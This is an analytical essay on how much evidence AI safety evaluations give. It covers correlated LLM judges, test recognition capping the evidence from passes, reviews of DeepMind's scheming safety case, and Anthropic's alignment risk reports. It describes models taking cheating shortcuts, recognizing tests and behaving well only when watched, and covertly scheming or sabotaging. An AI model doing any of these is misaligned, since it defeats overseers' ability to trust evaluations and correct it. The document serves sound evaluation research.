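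Shared errors also distort the scores of the models being judged. Suppose a judge answers the test questions itself and marks a model right whenever their answers match. If the judge is 80% accurate, a perfect model will score 80% and a copy of the judge will score 100%. Kim and colleagues observed this pattern in real data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

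### Checks that rely only on logic

Some checks need no assumption about independence. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree can't both be right. In the MT-Bench data, human experts who judged pairs of chatbot answers agreed with one another about 80% of the time. If each pair has one correct verdict, two experts who disagree on 20% of pairs must have error rates that average at least 10%. Their error rates could be much higher, because they could both be wrong on pairs where they agree.

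Corrada-Emmanuel turns this into an alarm and tests it on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. One grader is the combined vote of the benchmark's creators, and the other is GPT-4. The alarm uses only the number of times each grader gave each verdict.

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Smaller of the two | 4 | 10 | 3 |

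A grader that labels only 3 comparisons as ties can't correctly identify more than 3 ties, however many there are. The correct verdicts for 25 comparisons could be divided among the three options in 351 ways. For each, Corrada-Emmanuel checks whether both graders could exceed a chosen accuracy on every verdict. If no division allows it, the alarm goes off, because at least one grader must fall short on at least one verdict.

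Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any threshold above 46% would set off the alarm, but the counts in the table appear to support only a weaker alarm. If the true verdicts were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of each kind. A threshold above 68% would certainly set off the alarm, since the smaller counts add up to 17, which is 68% of 25. Corrada-Emmanuel also reports that GPT-4 recognized only about 14% of the comparisons that human experts had called ties. The method can therefore catch gross failures, but judges can perform much worse than its limits suggest.

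The alarm also can't show which grader is faulty or that the test has a correct answer key. If the two graders had given identical verdicts, it would not have gone off, even if every verdict was wrong.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

Even judges whose errors pass every test of independence may be measuring something other than what the evaluator intended. Suppose three judges are meant to detect harmful answers but instead respond to whether an answer sounds alarming, and the two properties match on 80% of items. The judges detect alarming answers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, with independent errors. Pairs of judges will then agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, as in the earlier example, and the formula will again give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But their accuracies at detecting harm are 74%, 68% and 62%.

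A fourth judge of the same kind would not expose the problem, because all the judges' verdicts are independent of one another given whether an answer sounds alarming. The formula has correctly measured how well they detect alarming-sounding answers. *Measurement in Science* likewise points out that a good statistical fit does not determine what a questionnaire measures.

The formula does rank these judges correctly and recover their relative advantage over guessing. The values of *c* for detecting harm are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.24, in the same proportions as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. This holds because each judge's verdicts are related to harm only through the alarming tone. The ranking can be wrong when some judges share errors that others do not, as the example of the 70% copies shows. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a set of possible ranks for each system instead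 of a single order, which is sensible whenever the judges may be related.

A small number of trusted labels can reveal many of the shared mistakes that agreement between judges hides. In the example of the 80% copies, the formula gives the copies perfect accuracy, which a single confirmed error would disprove. With 20 correctly labelled items, the evaluator has a 99% chance of finding at least one such error. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes before relying on a vote.

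Precise estimates need many more labels, and judges can replace only some of them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. The labels must also come from a source that does not share the judges' mistakes. Running a program provides such labels for whether it works. But people labeling whether an answer would have helped an attacker may rely on the same cue as the judges, the answer's alarming tone.

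## Whether results from several evaluations can be added up

An evaluator can add bits of evidence from several tests only if the results bear on the same pair of hypotheses and are independent given each hypothesis. AI developers run dozens of tests on a model and present the results together, so the strength of their case depends on how much those results overlap.

### Overlap between two tests

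Suppose a safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. A safe model is four times as likely to pass, so a pass provides 2 bits of evidence that the model is safe. The table shows how much evidence passing a second test adds if that test has the same overall pass rates for safe and unsafe models.

| Second test | Pass rate of safe models that passed the first | Pass rate of unsafe models that passed the first | Bits from passing both |
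|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent of the first | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Partly overlapping | 80% | 50% | 2.7 |
| A repeat of the first | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Aimed at different faults | 80% | 5% | 6 |

In the last row, the two passes together give more evidence of safety than the sum of what each gives alone, because an unsafe model that passes one test is especially likely to fail the other.

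Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, draw practical advice from the same algebra. Assurance 2.0 is their method for arguing that an engineered system is safe enough to use. They recommend looking for further evidence that would be surprising, given the evidence so far, unless the claim were true. After a long run of successful tests, another success would not be surprising, so an evaluator would learn more from a different method, such as static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it.

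### One cause behind ten passes

Suppose that a safe model passes each of ten tests with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Each pass then provides 2.25 bits of evidence that a model is safe. If the results are conditionally independent, ten passes provide 22.5 bits, which multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nearly six million.

But suppose there is an even chance that an unsafe model recognizes all the tests as tests and then passes them as often as a safe one would. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. An unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰, or 0.30. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the ten passes provide 1 bit of evidence.

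More tests would not help. Let *r* be the probability that an unsafe model recognizes the tests. Let *S* be the probability that a safe model passes all of them, and *U* the probability that an unsafe model does so without recognizing them. Then

likelihood ratio = *S* / (*rS* + (1 − *r*)*U*) ≤ 1/*r*

The inequality holds because (1 − *r*)*U* can't be negative. The passes therefore provide at most log₂(1/*r*) bits of evidence, no matter how many tests there are or how well they would catch a model that didn't recognize them.

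| Tests passed | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1% | *r* = 10% | *r* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 bits | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Any number | no limit | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.00 |

The regulator in the earlier example, who needed 6.6 bits before approving a release, could get them from such tests only if *r* was below 1%.

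The cap exists because recognition affects all the tests at once. If an unsafe model had an independent 50% chance of recognizing each test, ten passes would still provide 7.2 bits of evidence, and further passes would add more. A majority vote is limited in the same way when the judges share their mistakes.

Failures lose much less of their value as evidence. A safe model fails a given test 5% of the time. An unsafe one fails it 80% of the time when it doesn't recognize the test, and 42.5% of the time overall when *r* is one half. In the latter case, a single failure provides 3.1 bits of evidence for "unsafe" instead of 4.

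An evaluator who has reached the cap can raise it by finding evidence that *r* is lower. Lowering *r* from 50% to 10% raises the cap from 1 bit to 3.3 bits, which more tests of the same kind could not do. The evaluator can also add evidence that would not fail for the same reason. With two groups of tests, each with an independent 50% chance of being recognized, the cap is 2 bits.

Unanimous evidence can become weaker as it accumulates. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot found in Britain that was made either there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added the element, and those test positive 90% of the time. Five positive results in a row raise the probability of British origin from 50% to 95%. Twenty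 in a row raise it to only 62%, because such a long run of positives suggests that the pot came from one of those workshops.

The evidence from the pot declines instead of levelling off because contamination makes a positive result more probable than British clay does. In the example of the ten tests, the evidence levels off because an unsafe model that recognizes the tests passes exactly as often as a safe one. If such a model always passed, a perfect record would give 0.26 bits of evidence for safety after ten tests, and from the fourteenth test onwards it would be slight evidence against safety.

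### What is known about test recognition

Nobody has measured *r*, but some experiments show how much recognition can change a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat by taking a shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, the share fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%.

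Suppose a model takes no shortcuts in ten independent runs, and an evaluator wants to know whether it never takes them or takes them at its usual rate. If that rate is 34% and the model behaves as usual during the test, the runs provide 6.0 bits of evidence for "never". If the test lowers the rate to 7%, they provide 1.0 bits. With Fable 5.1's figures, the same ten runs provide 12.2 or 10.9 bits, so the announcement makes little difference. peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment and one added sentence.

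Anthropic also measures evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, during its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked this recognition to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

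Without that estimate, the 43% can't serve as *r*, because it is a share of transcripts and doesn't show whether recognition varies from test to test or extends to all of them. Ten passes in the example above would be worth 8.6 bits if unsafe models had an independent 43% chance of recognizing each test, but only 1.2 bits if 43% of unsafe models recognized every test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The model had said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

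### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that scheming on that scale would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation. It offers the model's poor results on two sets of tests as evidence that the model lacks these abilities.

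Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an outside review of this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each worked on it about one day a week for three months. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A likelihood ratio measures this, but they decided not to publish any ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to actual use.

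Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one pattern, so the reviewers did not count them as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

The reviewers gave their verdicts in words, on a scale from "strong confirmation" through "mixed or neutral" to "disconfirmation". For both abilities, they found moderate confirmation that Gemini does not reliably show the behaviour the tests measure, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the ability that would matter in deployment. A model might fail these tests because it is bad at using tools or gives up easily, or it might have the ability in a form the tests don't cover.

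The formula for the cap explains why the second verdict should be weaker. Suppose that every model without the dangerous ability fails the tests, and that a model with it would fail them half the time because the tests are too narrow. Even a perfectly clear set of failures then gives only 1 bit of evidence that the model lacks the ability. Adding more tests with the same gap would not raise this limit, just as adding more tests that the model can recognize would not. An evaluator could therefore be nearly certain that the model cannot do the tested tasks and still have learned little about whether it lacks the ability.

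The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the process made them examine it from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They still recommend it to reviewers who have time. Part of the trouble may be that verdicts in words form an ordinal scale. There is no rule for how many weak confirmations make a moderate one, so a decision-maker can't combine the verdicts on different branches of the argument. Withholding the numbers avoided a false appearance of precision, but the judgements were still subjective, since "moderate" is as much a matter of opinion as a likelihood ratio of 5.

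### The case for numbers

The DeepMind review did not publish ratios, but this was hardly a rejection of Bloomfield's method, since he helped to design and write the review. In 2022 he and Rushby recommended numbers mainly as an aid to judgement, and they advise against using any numerical score as a rigid test of whether evidence is good enough.

Their first argument is that estimating a probability makes people consider things they would otherwise skip. To calculate Turing and Good's weight of evidence, an assessor has to ask how probable the result would be if the claim were false. Using numbers can also help assessors notice inconsistent judgements that they would miss if they said only "moderate confirmation". Suppose an assessor thinks a test result raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. The same assessor gives the result a probability of 95% if the claim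 is true and 80% overall, a factor of 1.19. Bayes' theorem requires the two factors to be equal, so at least one estimate must change.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends a Bayesian belief network when pieces of evidence depend on one another. The network is a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability table for each. Assessors can change one value and see how the others change. In the paper's software testing example, engineers derive both the program and the oracle, the standard for judging the program's outputs, from the same specification, so an error in the specification can affect both. With invented probabilities, a correct program passes its tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, so a pass provides 1.6 bits of evidence that the program is correct. If the engineers first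 check that the specification is suitable for testing, the rates become 99.45% and 13.33%, and a pass on the same tests provides 2.9 bits.

The hardest part is choosing the rule for combining the numbers. The 2025 report applies several rules to an argument with three parts, in which assessors have 90%, 85% and 80% confidence respectively.

| How the three parts support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
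|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | at least 55% |
| All are necessary, and they are independent | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Each removes doubts, but they all remove the same ones | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 99.7% |

The choice of rule matters far more here than small errors in the three inputs, and it determines whether adding a part raises or lowers confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used rules of the first two kinds on a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend those rules for general use, because under them confidence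 falls at every step up the argument, whatever its structure.

Bloomfield and Rushby's replacement has its own problem with independence. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim about a program and static analysis gives 90%. If the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% are independent, they multiply to 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are independent, and multiply again to get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, though a second favourable result should not reduce confidence. The drop occurs because multiplying by 90% counts the claim as false whenever the methods are not independent. In the worst case, the second method would add nothing and confidence would stay at 95%. Averaging the two cases, weighted 90% to 10%, gives about 99%.

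Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of problems with both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people involved in the decision understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated what they didn't know, while engineers had serious concerns that they could express only in words. These examples are a reason to publish numbers together with the assumptions that produced them, so that readers can change an assumption and recalculate.

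### Models that trained until they passed

The calculations so far assume that testers examine a finished model. Developers also test models during training and change the ones that do badly, which can make a later pass weaker evidence.

The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train a model with a randomly chosen method and test it only at the end, a pass provides 3.2 bits of evidence and raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 50%. If they instead reward the model during training for passing the test, the post argues that the probability will probably stay near 10%. It assumes that a small change to any misaligned model is enough to make it pass. Nearly all models then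 pass, whether or not they are aligned, so a pass provides almost no evidence of alignment.

Training on a test can still make models safer. Suppose it corrects half the misaligned models that would have failed and only gets the other half to pass. About 50 of every 100 models would then be aligned, instead of 10. But a pass would not help anyone tell which 50, and evidence that training had corrected any of them would have to come from elsewhere.

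The post recommends discarding a model that fails and trying another method. In its example, the first model to pass still has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many others failed before it. A commenter objected that training methods may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the methods work and a 90% chance that none do. Developers who keep trying will eventually get a pass either way, so a pass alone is no evidence that the model is aligned.

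The strength of the evidence then depends on the number of attempts. If the first model passes, the result is 3.2 bits of evidence for alignment. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out. If two fail before the third passes, the total is 3.2 bits against alignment. A developer who reports only the final pass leaves out the number of earlier failures, which readers need to weigh the result.

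Real development lies between these cases, because developers learn from failures without necessarily training on the test. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect measures of alignment. How well developers can measure alignment afterwards depends on what they leave out of training. This is a good reason to keep some tests out of training, though even these lose value if developers keep revising the model in response to the results.

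### The dispute over alignment assessments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", based on the company's August 2026 Risk Report. A blog post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, outlines the report's reasoning. Anthropic divides the risk into several terms, treats each as a product of three factors, and gives most factors a verbal level such as "low" or "somewhat low". These levels are hard to multiply because if "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of three low factors can be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand.

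Many of the report's arguments share the premise that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight unnoticed. If the premise is true, the absence of signs of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but if it is false, all the arguments that depend on it fail together. Someone who thinks a dangerously misaligned model would have a 10% chance of showing no signs can get at most 3.3 bits of evidence against misalignment from their absence, however many places Anthropic has looked.

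Anthropic gives reasons to think the chance is small. It has stress-tested its alignment assessment and considers it robust to evaluation awareness. It also thinks that training is unlikely to have fitted its models to the assessment, and that the assessment offers many opportunities for signs of misalignment to appear. Its earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also concluded that there was little risk of such fitting. The outline calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" but accepts that together they make severe and pervasive misalignment seem unlikely.

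METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how reliably it would detect misalignment. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some low-severity misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. Those misses are more informative than a general worry about sensitivity because, like a missed positive control, they are known cases that the test failed to detect. However, a test can miss minor faults and still catch serious ones.

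Anthropic and METR have agreed more about the level of risk than about the evidence for it. When Anthropic published a pilot risk report in 2025, METR and an internal review team both agreed that the risk was very low but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. These positions are consistent if the assessment of low risk rests largely on other considerations, such as the limits of the model's abilities.

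According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from their behaviour. In an account of its audits, Anthropic says it chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but that this is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition. The UK's AI Security Institute presents the findings of its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, and warns that its tests might miss such a tendency.

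Anthropic responds by maintaining several parallel lines of argument, which helps to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason. Developers and critics could make their disagreement more precise by each stating the probability that a seriously misaligned model would have passed the whole assessment. If a safe model would almost certainly pass, someone who gives a probability of 50% should count the pass as about 1 bit of evidence, and someone who gives 5% should count it as about 4.3 bits.
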